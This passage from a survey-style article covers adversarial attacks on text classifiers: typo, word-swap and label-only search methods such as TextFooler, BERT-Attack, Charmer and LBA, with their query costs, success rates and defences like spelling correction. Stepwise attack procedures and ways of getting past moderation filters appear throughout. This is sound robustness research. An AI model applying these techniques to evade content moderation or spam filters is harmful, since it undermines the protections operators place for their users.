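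Including failures can also lower the mean. Suppose the five failures had each ended after 2 queries because the program ran out of permitted edits. The mean over all texts would then be 31, compared with 60 for successes alone, so an attack can appear to need fewer queries because it gives up early.

*Robustness metrics*, the documentation of a package for testing image classifiers, defines its average over successes only and includes that restriction in the metric's name. Many papers on text give only a "mean number of queries". For an attacker who can make a limited number of queries, a more useful figure is the success rate within a budget *B*, the share of all *N* texts that flip after at most *B* queries. In the invented example, it is 20% for a budget of 50, 50% for a budget of 100, and still 50% for any larger budget.

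The success rate itself has a trap in it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, introduced a software library that packages published attacks as ready-made recipes. In one of their tests, a small neural network labelled 77.30% of film-review sentences correctly, and 59.01% after an attack with typos. The network got 41% of the sentences wrong in the end, but it had got 23% wrong before anyone touched them. The attack flipped about 24% of the sentences that the network had labelled correctly. (The general formula is 1 minus accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it.)

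An attack's query count also depends on whether repeated submissions are included. The library stores the model's output for every text it has already tried, and this alone makes one attack based on a genetic algorithm five times faster. Most of that attack's submissions must therefore be repeats, and leaving them out would greatly reduce its query count.

### Three attacks on film reviews

Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, asked whether common users could carry out such attacks with few changes and few queries. No users took part. The team ran three recipes from the TextAttack library against five models fine-tuned to sort Rotten Tomatoes reviews into positive and negative:

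- BERTAttack replaces words with ones that a separate BERT model proposes.
- ChecklistAttack, in the paper's description, makes a more constrained choice from a predefined checklist.
- TypoAttack changes characters within words.

The last column below is the mean number of queries divided by the misclassification rate. It is not in the paper, and the calculation assumes that the mean covers all the attacked texts.

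| Model | Attack | Misclassification rate | Mean words changed | Mean queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERTAttack | 100% | 3.09 | 135.17 | 135 |
| | ChecklistAttack | 40% | 1.06 | 2.17 | 5 |
| | TypoAttack | 50% | 1.58 | 381.10 | 762 |
| RoBERTa | BERTAttack | 80% | 3.14 | 104.5 | 131 |
| | ChecklistAttack | 20% | 1.15 | 2.25 | 11 |
| | TypoAttack | 50% | 1.82 | 356.62 | 713 |
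| DistilBERT | BERTAttack | 100% | 3.08 | 104.86 | 105 |
| | ChecklistAttack | 30% | 1.12 | 2.10 | 7 |
| | TypoAttack | 50% | 1.64 | 355.20 | 710 |
| ALBERT | BERTAttack | 90% | 2.48 | 98.67 | 110 |
| | ChecklistAttack | 10% | 1.09 | 2.11 | 21 |
| | TypoAttack | 80% | 1.70 | 339.15 | 424 |
| XLNet | BERTAttack | 100% | 2.43 | 85.33 | 85 |
| | ChecklistAttack | 10% | 1.08 | 2.20 | 22 |
| | TypoAttack | 90% | 1.62 | 362.89 | 403 |

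BERTAttack fooled the models most often, changing two or three words and using around a hundred queries. TypoAttack changed fewer words but needed three or four times as many queries. ChecklistAttack needed only about two queries but usually failed. Vitorino and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of all three may outweigh their benefits against a real system, where an attacker may be unable to send hundreds of near-identical texts. They suggest that constrained attacks like ChecklistAttack may be more practical.

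These numbers are somewhat suspect, partly because the "large language models" in the title are all relatives of BERT, fine-tuned for the task. The study included no prompted classifiers, so its results don't show how many edits or queries it would take to evade one.

### How many reviews

Vitorino and colleagues don't say how many of the dataset's 10,662 reviews they attacked. All fifteen misclassification rates are multiples of 10%. A sample of ten reviews would produce that pattern, but so would rounding, and the paper calls its 100% rates approximate.

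The query averages suggest a sample size of ten. An average of ten or fewer whole numbers is a fraction with a denominator of at most ten. Only about a third of two-decimal endings can come from rounding such a fraction, but fourteen of the fifteen query averages have one of those endings (135.17 is 811/6 rounded, for instance). The averages for words changed don't fit, since ten whole numbers can't average 3.09. The query averages are therefore a strong hint, not proof. If the sample size was ten, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

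A worse possibility is that ChecklistAttack flipped no reviews at all. The paper defines the misclassification rate as the share of texts that the model got wrong, without saying that the model had got them right before the attack. ChecklistAttack's rates were 40% for BERT, 20% for RoBERTa, 30% for DistilBERT, and 10% for ALBERT and XLNet. If these were all mistakes that the models made before any attack, then out of ten reviews, 6 would remain for BERT, 8 for RoBERTa, 7 for DistilBERT, and 9 for ALBERT and XLNet. BERTAttack's query averages fit these numbers as denominators.

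Five of the other ten query averages fit this reading and five don't, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it is correct. It is safest to treat ChecklistAttack's rates only as upper limits.

Asthana and colleagues ran the same typo attack on a much larger sample, with a limit of 500 queries per text, and attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, the attack succeeded 59% of the time across BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which is near the middle of the range for typos. On full-length IMDB reviews, it succeeded 19% of the time. XLNet was slightly the hardest of the three models to fool over all twelve attacks and six datasets, so its 90% for typos in the smaller study looks like a result of sampling chance.

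### What the three attacks do

According to the source code of the TextAttack library, its typo recipe swaps neighbouring letters, deletes or inserts letters, and replaces letters with adjacent keys. It doesn't change the first or last letter of a word, and it ignores words of fewer than four letters. By default it may change only one word per text, but Vitorino and colleagues report averages of 1.58 to 1.82 words. They must have raised the limit, probably to two, though they don't mention it. A small edit takes hundreds of queries because the search tests all the permitted typos before choosing one.

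BERTAttack would take more queries, and perhaps succeed more often, if it considered more candidate words. According to TextAttack's documentation, its BERTAttack recipe now considers 8 by default instead of the 48 used in the original BERTAttack paper, because 48 made it too slow. Vitorino and colleagues don't state which number they used.

ChecklistAttack only contracts or expands phrases, such as "is not" and "isn't", and changes names, numbers and places. It can't alter "I hate this so much!", which contains none of these. Of the attacks, this is the one the paper's description is most likely to mislead people about, because a "checklist" of suitable replacements sounds like a list of synonyms. The attack comes from a method for testing whether a model's answer stays the same when it should. For example, the sentiment of a review should stay the same when the reviewer's city changes.

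The two queries per review probably include one for the unaltered text. If so, the program tried little more than one altered version of each review. It used few queries and mostly failed because it had almost nothing to try, so the low query count is weak evidence that it is practical.

### A thousand messages or one

Taken at face value, the figures for BERT give these costs per success:

- ChecklistAttack: 2.17 / 0.40 ≈ 5 queries
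- BERTAttack: 135.17 / 1.00 ≈ 135 queries
- TypoAttack: 381.10 / 0.50 ≈ 762 queries

Successes per query is the right measure for a spammer who doesn't mind which messages pass. With 10,000 queries and enough messages, the spammer could expect about 1,840 successes from ChecklistAttack, 74 from BERTAttack and 13 from TypoAttack. Getting 1,840 successes would take about 4,600 different messages, which would have to contain names, numbers or contractions as often as the reviews do.

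On these figures, ChecklistAttack gives someone with a single post a 40% chance of success after about two queries, and then it runs out of edits to try. Five queries don't guarantee a success, because the attack can't flip the other 60% of texts however many queries it's allowed. BERTAttack needs 25 times as many queries per success, but it's the better choice for this person if the operator allows a few hundred. If the operator allows only ten, they can't choose between the attacks from the table, since BERTAttack's mean of 135 queries doesn't show how many reviews flipped within the first ten. They would need the success rate within ten queries, which Vitorino and colleagues don't report.

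The calculation also depends on what the mean covers. The paper says that it counts the attempts until a text was misclassified, which suggests successes only, and then that it averages over "all perturbed text samples", which may include failures. If *s* is the success rate and the mean covers successes only, then

queries per success = (mean over successes) + ((1 − s) / s) × (mean over failures).

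A failed typo search has usually tried every typo it's allowed, so it probably uses at least as many queries as a successful one. On this reading, 762 queries is a minimum. If four of the ten reviews were misclassified from the start, TypoAttack flipped only one of the remaining six on BERT, using about 2,300 queries. BERTAttack's average of 135 queries hardly changes under any of these readings, because the three averages are nearly the same when almost every attack succeeds.

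### Counting only valid successes

The rates in the table don't account for how people judged the altered reviews. Vitorino and colleagues note that reviews sometimes lose coherence when BERTAttack replaces words. In their example, "ample opportunity for large-scale action and suspense" becomes "ample need for large-scale action and screenplay".

The valid success rate equals the attack success rate multiplied by the share of flipped texts that people still put in the original class. Evaluators can estimate it by forbidding doubtful edits during the search, or by letting the search run and asking people to classify the flipped texts afterwards.

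Morris and colleagues, in their re-examination of TextFooler's synonym swaps, first asked people whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". They then rebuilt the attack with stricter rules. TextFooler represents each word as a list of numbers and compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists,

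cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point the same way. TextFooler accepts a replacement at 0.5. The stricter version requires 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, values that the team chose from people's ratings, and it rejects any edit that a grammar checker flags. Ratings on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the success rate against BERT collapsed.

| Benchmark | TextFooler | With strict rules |
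|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in success comes from the rule on similar words. When Morris and colleagues dropped only that rule, success on Rotten Tomatoes went back up to 52.9%. Dropping only the sentence rule gave 28.7%, and dropping only the grammar checker gave 11.6%. An attacker who doesn't care about grammar therefore gains almost nothing in this kind of attack. The strict rules apply to synonym swaps, though, not typos.

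The mean number of queries can be misleading. In a separate comparison on Rotten Tomatoes in the same study, the attack had 91.1% success with a mean of 77.0 queries under the loose rules, and 10.6% success with a mean of 27.1 under the strict rules. The strict attack therefore used about a third as many queries on average. But if the means include failed attacks, it used about 256 queries per success, compared with 85 under the loose rules. The strict rules leave fewer edits to try, so failed attacks end sooner and lower the mean.

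More searching recovers little of the lost success. Morris and colleagues also ran a genetic algorithm, which recombines many altered versions of a text, under the same strict rules. Its success rate was 12.0% instead of 10.6%, with an average of 4,432 queries.

The share of such reviews that can be validly flipped may be higher than one in ten. A strict filter also rejects good edits that it can't recognise, and preserving meaning is a stricter test than preserving class, since a review can change slightly in meaning and still be plainly negative. Asthana and colleagues instead had people rate the texts after the attacks. Five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, and a text counted as keeping its class if the median rating fell on the correct side of the midpoint. For SST-2, 50.7% of the successful attacks passed. At that rate, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would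 produce a valid flip about 30% of the time. However, the 50.7% is pooled over twelve attacks, and texts altered only by typos may keep their class more often than texts with swapped words.

About 81% of the flipped abusive comments were real evasions. A one-line film review can depend on a single adjective, but an abusive comment probably stays abusive after someone softens one word. Halving the number of flipped texts to estimate real evasions, as is appropriate for film reviews, would therefore give too low an estimate for moderation.

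## Changing one letter or one word

Changing one letter in a short text often flips the classifier's label. It usually works by turning a word the classifier relies on into one missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary. An attacker can also replace the whole word with another real word. Operators have to treat these cases differently, because a spelling corrector can repair "beuatiful" but will not flag a correctly spelled replacement.

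### How a misspelt word falls apart

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. A word in the vocabulary becomes a single token. For any other word, the tokenizer splits off the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder until nothing is left. It marks every piece after the first with "##".

"Useless" is in the vocabulary of the lower-case version of BERT, but its misspellings aren't.

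| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| useless | useless |
| useles | use, ##les |
| uselesss | useless, ##s |

The model learned what "useless" tends to mean from the many training sentences that contain it. But "useles" gives it only "use", which is neutral, and an ending that many unrelated words share. The extra "s" in "uselesss" should affect the model much less, because the first token is still the whole word "useless".

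In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect across five families of tokenizers. Replacing one character at random changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, counting insertions, deletions and replacements, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also tested CANINE, a model that treats every character as a token, so replacing a character can't change how a word is split. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity test, compared with 49% to 55% for three models that split words into fragments.

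The fragments of a misspelt word still carry some meaning. Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens and found that word edits shifted the model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as character edits did. Later layers can partly recover a misspelt word from its fragments and the words around it. Whether the label flips depends on how much they recover and how close the text was to the decision boundary.

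### One chosen letter against BERT

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) searched for the typos that most harm a classifier, since a random typo often lands on a word that doesn't matter. Their program could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, insert one, or replace one with a letter from an adjacent key. It did not change the first or last letter of any word, and it skipped common function words and words of fewer than four letters. It tried every permitted edit until the label flipped. For two-letter attacks, it kept the single edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most, then tried every permitted edit on the remaining words.

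One of the film reviews reads, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness." Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" flipped the label from positive to negative. So did changing "downbeat" to "dwnbeat", although "downbeat" doesn't praise the film.

Over the whole test set, changing one letter per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and changing two cut it to 24.6%. One edit was therefore enough to cause an error on about 49% of the sentences that BERT had labelled correctly, and two edits on about 73%. Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 of the misclassified reviews, and the readers judged that 48 (96%) still had their original sentiment. The sample is small, but that share is much higher than the 50.7% that Asthana and colleagues found for film-review sentences across twelve attacks, many of which swapped words.

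Insertions were the most effective type of edit. Inserting one letter lowered accuracy to 46.2%, compared with 54.3% for replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key, 59.2% for dropping a letter and 64.1% for swapping two letters. This is probably because there are more possible insertions. Under these rules, "beautiful" allows 6 swaps and 7 drops, but 208 insertions (any of 26 letters in any of eight gaps). Each can produce a different sequence of fragments, and the attacker needs only one that fools the classifier.

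An older kind of classifier looks up whole words and treats all unfamiliar ones as the same "unknown" token, which gives an attacker far fewer options. One edit lowered the accuracy of such a model from 79.2% to 58.6%, a much smaller loss than BERT's. A small network that read single characters did about as badly as BERT, with its accuracy falling from 70.3% to 32.6%.

This seems to contradict the CANINE result, where reading single characters helped. But Tao and colleagues used random letters, which measure the average damage, and Pruthi and colleagues picked the most damaging letter out of hundreds. A model can cope well with typical typos and still have a few that break it. (CANINE also had far more training than the small network, so the comparison isn't clean.)

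The 45.8% is therefore a worst case for edits, with no limit on queries. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may get only a few queries, and the typo attack in Vitorino and colleagues' tests used more than 300 per review.

### What a spelling corrector recovers

One defence is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser for this and compared it with an existing spell checker, After the Deadline, and with two ways of retraining BERT on misspelt reviews.

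| Protection | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Retraining on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Retraining on typos that fooled the model | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words left as typed | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed to a larger recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
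| Recogniser, unknown words replaced with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best version recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to either one or two edits, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2 points. Retraining barely helps against one edit and makes accuracy worse against two. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the retrained models didn't generalise to attacks on words they hadn't seen misspelt.

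The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and an unordered collection of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, so swaps have no effect. With unknown words replaced by "a", accuracy under swaps is 88.3%, the same as with no attack.

More accurate spelling correction didn't always give better protection. Passing unknown words to the larger recogniser cut the share of wrongly restored words from 10.6% to 6.9%, yet replacing them with "a" protected BERT slightly more. Always using "a" gives an attacker fewer different inputs to try on the classifier than the recogniser's varied wrong guesses do. But on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, replacing unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84%, because it overwrote correctly spelled names.

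### Attacks that ignore the corrector's rules

These recovery figures assume that the attacker edits only the inside of longer words. That rule comes from research showing that people can read words with jumbled inner letters, but someone trying to get past a filter has no reason to follow it.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) dropped the rule. Its attack, Charmer, can insert, delete or replace any character, including a space. On film-review sentences it flipped every label that BERT had got right, with an average of 1.47 edits, and a single edit was enough for 64% of them. A faster version of the attack succeeded on 95.5% of sentences against Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model used as a prompted classifier, with an average of 2.55 edits. That version averaged 1.74 edits on BERT, so it needed less than one extra edit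 on average against the larger model.

Charmer needs few edits but many queries. It ranks positions by testing each one, which takes about 214 queries for an average sentence in this dataset, and then tries every available character at the best 20. Assuming an alphabet of 70 characters, each edit takes roughly 1,600 queries in total. Charmer also needs confidence scores. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a program to check similarity of meaning, which can miss a change such as "now" to "not", so the 100% is an upper limit on valid successes.

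They then tested Charmer against two defences, Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser and robust encoding. Robust encoding groups similarly spelled words and gives the classifier one code per group, so a typo has no effect if the misspelled word stays in the same group. With all the original rules in force, Charmer succeeded on 96.7% of sentences against unprotected BERT, 70.3% with the recogniser and 1.0% with robust encoding. The next table shows the results after they lifted the rules.

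| Rule lifted | Success against the recogniser | Success against robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Leave short words alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Keep the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Keep the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

With no rules, the attack needed an average of 1.28 edits against the recogniser, fewer than against BERT alone. Robust encoding also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 92.4% to 83.9%.

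The bottom of the table may overstate the problem, because an operator can enforce the lower-case rule with text normalisation, which here means converting or removing every other character before the corrector runs. This works only if the service can do without accents and other alphabets. But an operator can't make writers leave the first and last letters of a word unchanged, and lifting either of those rules alone undid most of the protection.

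Other edits exploit the difference between what people see and what a tokenizer receives. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) reports that Boucher and colleagues fooled text classifiers with sentences that looked unchanged to readers. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen moderation systems on visually altered text with a limit of three queries. People recognised over 86% of the harmful content, while the systems detected less than 1%.

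### When one word carries the score

In a linear spam filter, removing a word lowers the score by that word's weight. A neural network combines words in more complicated ways, but changing one word in a short review can have a similar effect. Suppose a classifier scores "positive" 3.2 points above "negative", and replacing "wonderful" with a neutral word reduces that margin by 3.5 (invented figures). The label then flips to "negative".

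A word that appears mostly in one class of the training data can also push a text towards that class, even when the word is irrelevant. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that a classifier repeatedly labelled business stories as technology news when they inserted "online".

They had noticed that attacks with permission to change many words often changed just one. On film reviews, this was true of 49% of TextFooler's successes and 66% of those of CLARE, another word-level attack. To study the weakness directly, they defined two measures. Take the texts that a classifier *f* labels correctly, and let *V* be its vocabulary. For a word *w*,

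κ(w) = (number of these texts that flip when *w* replaces one of their words) / (number of these texts),

where a text counts if the replacement works at any position. κ measures a word's power to flip labels. The classifier's resistance is

ρ(f) = 1 − (average of κ(w) over all words in V).

For example, take four texts and a vocabulary of three words. If "dull" can flip two texts, "online" one and "the" none, their κ values are 50%, 25% and 0%. The average is 25%, so ρ is 75%.

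Xu and colleagues computed both measures exactly for BERT by trying every word at every position, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news stories and 115 for film reviews. The last row below, which isn't in their paper, is 1 − ρ multiplied by a vocabulary size of 30,000.

| | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that 95% of words can flip | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
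| Share that the most powerful 0.1% of words can flip | as much as 38.7% | as much as 49.4% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Words that can flip an average text | about 2,700 | about 4,900 |

Nearly any word in the vocabulary can change a classifier's label on one film review in eight when it replaces a single word. Most of those words can't be strong evidence for any label, so the change probably comes from losing the original word. For example, replacing the only adjective in a one-line review removes the evidence for its label, whatever the new word is.

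For the same reason, κ and ρ overstate the danger. Neither measures whether the meaning has changed, so replacing "good" with "bad" counts as a flip. The attack that Xu and colleagues built on κ tries the 50 most powerful words at every position, then picks the flipped version that best preserves meaning and fluency. It succeeded on 82.7% of news stories and 93.5% of film reviews, and people judged that 87% and 93% of the altered texts, respectively, kept their original label. Multiplying each success rate by the matching share gives valid success rates of roughly 72% and 87% with one word changed.

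An ordinary user would have trouble repeating this. A 32-word film review has 1,600 combinations of position and word to try, and finding the 50 words quickly requires gradients. But anyone with the list needs only black-box access to use it, and Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could leak the list.

Spelling correction can't help here, so the operator has to change the classifier itself. Xu and colleagues retrained BERT on texts with single words replaced. The attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on news and from 93.5% to 61.8% on film reviews, while accuracy on ordinary texts changed by no more than a point.

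On film reviews from the training set, the fast estimate of ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8%, but on unseen reviews it rose only from 77.2% to 83.1%. Even at 99.8%, an attacker would have about 60 words to choose from, any one of which can flip an average review.

### Typos and current large models

Almost everything above concerns BERT, which was released in 2018. Few researchers have searched for the most damaging letter change in attacks on newer models, so the evidence for those models has to come mostly from studies of random or careless typos.

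*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong et al., 2025) compared old and new models on the same sentiment texts. A misspelling changed whether the answer was right in 4% of cases for a fine-tuned BERT, 6% for Claude 3.5, and none for GPT-4o, GPT-5 or the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. With only about 100 texts, a true rate of up to about 4% could still produce no observed changes, so the improvement over BERT may be smaller than it looks.

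The 4% for BERT is more informative when compared with Pruthi and colleagues' 49%, which also comes from small misspellings in sentiment texts. The main difference is that Pruthi and colleagues searched for a letter that would fool the model, and Otmakhova and colleagues didn't. A similar gap could exist for GPT-5, but we can't estimate its size from GPT-5's zero.

Other classification tests also suggest that recent models cope with ordinary typos, though unevenly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another nearly as accurately with 10% typos as with none. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier work in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which had 41 prompted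 models sort short requests by what the user wanted, found a large difference between two Qwen models. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate model on clean text but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B, so an operator can't judge how well a model handles typos from its accuracy on clean text.

Small edits lower accuracy more on harder tasks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one adjacent-key error into 10% of the words in four reasoning tests. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and with its thinking mode on, from 90.5% to 75.8%. On multiple-choice exams, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that the most damaging kind of word-level change, a group that includes typos and stray spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Typos alone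 lowered Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%.

The change since BERT is that a stray typo now seldom alters a large model's answer to a simple question, such as whether a review is favourable. None of these studies covers the newest models, and the most recent one tested is GPT-5.4. The most recent model tested with letters chosen to fool it is Llama 2-Chat, from 2023.

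Spelling correction also seems to help these models less. Zhu and colleagues tried a spell checker and had models repair the text themselves, but neither consistently recovered the lost accuracy. A perfect corrector would restore the original text, so the remaining loss must come from missed or wrong corrections. On school maths problems, damaged numbers caused most of the failures, and a spell checker cannot recover the number the writer meant. This matters much less for film reviews. Tao and colleagues likewise expect clean-up to help large language models less than it helps the smaller models used in search.

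They had more success training on noisy text, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on film-review sentences by 5%, 6% and 19% when 10%, 20% and 30% of the text was corrupted, with no loss on clean sentences. But the corruption was again random, so this training may not protect against an attacker who chooses the edits. Pruthi and colleagues found that training BERT on random typos gave no protection against chosen ones.

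## Searching for edits with scores or with labels alone

A program that looks for a harmful typo by trial and error tests hundreds of edits, mostly on words that don't matter. With score access, it can first find the words that matter. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace whole words, use one query per word to rank the words by importance, then replace them starting from the top. This ranking doesn't work with label-only access, because removing a single word seldom changes the label. Other search methods work with labels alone, and within 50 queries some of them flip the labels of far more texts than TextFooler does with scores, though they change more words.

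### Ranking words by taking them out

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler for an attacker who sees a confidence score with every label. The program submits the text once for each of its words, each time with that word missing. A word's importance is the resulting drop in the score of the true class *Y*:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If removing the word changes the label, the program also adds the rise in the new class's score, which moves the word up the ranking.

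Suppose a classifier scores "a dull but pretty film" at 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive (invented figures). Removing "dull" changes the scores to 0.35 and 0.65, which flips the label. The importance of "dull" is therefore the 0.55 drop in the negative score plus the 0.55 rise in the positive score, or 1.10. Removing "film" instead lowers the negative score to 0.89, an importance of 0.01, and removing "pretty" raises it to 0.97, an importance of −0.07. The attacker should start with "dull" because it has the highest importance.

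The second stage looks for replacements.

1. Drop function words such as "the" from the ranking.
2. For the most important word left, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the meaning of the whole sentence close enough to the original, as measured by a separate program.
3. Submit the text with each of these replacements in turn.
4. If any of them flips the label, choose the flipped version closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowered the true class's score the most, and move on to the next word.

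Jin and colleagues' paper sets the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.7, which is stricter than the 0.5 that Morris and colleagues give for the program they re-examined.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the two stages but changed how each works. They rank words by replacing each one with a blank instead of deleting it, and they get replacements from a second BERT model, which still predicts words from their context as BERT was originally trained to do. The attacker runs this model once on their own computer to list the likeliest words for every position, which uses no queries. They leave the original word visible to the model because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The model still doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, since both can be plausible in context, so for reviews they also remove antonyms with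 a dictionary.

BERT-Attack stops at the first replacement that flips the label, while TextFooler tests every candidate for that word before choosing one. Stopping early saves queries, but a later candidate may be closer in meaning to the original.

### Where the queries go

For a text of *n* words, either attack needs about

Q = 1 + n + m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k

queries: one for the original text, *n* for the ranking, and m_i for the replacements it tests for the *i*-th of the *k* words it works on. TextFooler tests at most 50 replacements per word, so it can't use more than 1 + 51n queries. That is 1,021 for a 20-word text and 10,966 for a 215-word one.

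In practice it uses far fewer. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, measured TextFooler's averages on four kinds of text to set query budgets for their experiments. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

| Texts | Average length in words | Average queries | Spent on ranking | Spent on replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 110 | 21 | 89 |
| News stories | 43 | 255 | 44 | 211 |
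| Business reviews | 152 | 406 | 153 | 253 |
| Full film reviews | 215 | 733 | 216 | 517 |

A full review is nearly eleven times as long as a review sentence, but attacking it takes less than seven times as many queries. The number of ranking queries grows in proportion to length, while the number of replacement queries depends on how many words the attacker has to try replacing before the label flips. Without a ranking, testing 50 replacements for every word of a 20-word sentence would take 1,000 queries and cover only single-word edits.

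Guo and colleagues don't say which classifier these averages come from, and the number of queries depends on the classifier. In Jin and colleagues' tests against BERT, TextFooler needed 166 queries for a review sentence and 1,134 for a full review. Against two older kinds of network, it needed only about 125 for a sentence and between 524 and 666 for a full review. On full reviews against BERT, it changed about 13 words and used about 918 queries on replacements, or about 70 per changed word. Since each word's list holds at most 50 replacements, TextFooler must have spent many of those queries on words it left unchanged or on reviews whose classification it never changed.

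BERT-Attack needed 454 queries for a full film review, and TextFooler needed 1,134. Ranking the words took about 216 queries in both attacks, so BERT-Attack used 238 on replacements and TextFooler used 918. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words (4.4% instead of 6.1%) and left BERT with slightly lower accuracy (11.4% instead of 13.6%). On news articles averaging 885 words, BERT-Attack used 1,558 queries, more than half of them for ranking. An attacker with a long text would save more queries by ranking sentences or paragraphs first than by finding better synonyms.

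The ranking is still worth the queries it takes. Li and colleagues compared both attacks with an earlier one based on a genetic algorithm. The earlier attack used 6,493 queries per full review and still left BERT with 45.7% accuracy, although that figure comes from only 50 reviews.

### Small budgets

The averages don't show how often an attack succeeds if the attacker has to stop early. Guo and colleagues also ran TextFooler against BERT with a fixed number of queries per review sentence. It changed BERT's label for 14% of the sentences within 50 queries, 52% within 100 and 73% within 150.

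The formula explains the slow start. An attacker with 20 queries can't finish the ranking. An attacker with 50 has about 29 left after the ranking, which may not be enough to try every replacement for one word. With 100 queries, about 79 are left, enough for one full list of 50 replacements and part of another.

TextBugger, which also ranks words by score but mixes character changes with word changes, flipped more sentences than TextFooler within 50 queries (33%) but fewer within 150 (63%). It probably has fewer edits to test per word, so it reaches the second and third words sooner but runs out of edits to try earlier.

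### Starting on the wrong side of the boundary

An attacker who sees only labels will usually get "negative" after removing either "dull" or "film" from a harsh review, so the two words look equally unimportant.

One solution is to start with a text that the classifier already gets wrong. The attacker replaces random words with random synonyms until the label flips, then restores original words wherever the label stays flipped. Each query is informative because the text is close to the decision boundary, so restoring a word could flip the label back. Lowd and Meek's spam search used the same principle, starting from an ordinary email.

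This approach, which researchers call outside-in, leaves the attacker with a flipped but badly damaged text. The published methods differ mainly in how they repair it. Guo and colleagues describe the main ones as follows:

- HLBB keeps a population of altered texts and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which takes many queries because the whole population needs testing.
- LeapAttack represents words as lists of numbers, estimates from trial substitutions which direction in that space leads towards a better text, and then moves to an actual word in that direction. TextHoaxer, an earlier method, also estimates directions of this kind.
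- HQA-Attack works out which positions matter and tests one intermediate synonym at each to predict a good direction, so it doesn't have to submit every synonym.

Guo and colleagues criticise all of these for being greedy. Once such a search has settled a position, it doesn't return to it, even if a later change makes a different choice better. Testing every combination of positions would solve this, but there are far too many. Their method, LBA, draws combinations at random and uses what it has learned to decide which ones to query.

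### How LBA decides what to submit

LBA adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. It starts with a randomly altered text that flips the label, then restores some of the original words. After that, it changes only the positions that still differ from the original.

1. Pick one of the positions at random and put a random synonym there. This gives a candidate x′, which competes with the current text x*.
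2. Calculate an acceptance rate α for the candidate from the formulas below.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and a preset limit β. If α is smaller, discard the candidate without submitting it.
4. Otherwise submit the candidate and make it the current text. If the label is still wrong, try to restore more original words and keep the best flipped version found so far.
5. Repeat until the queries run out.

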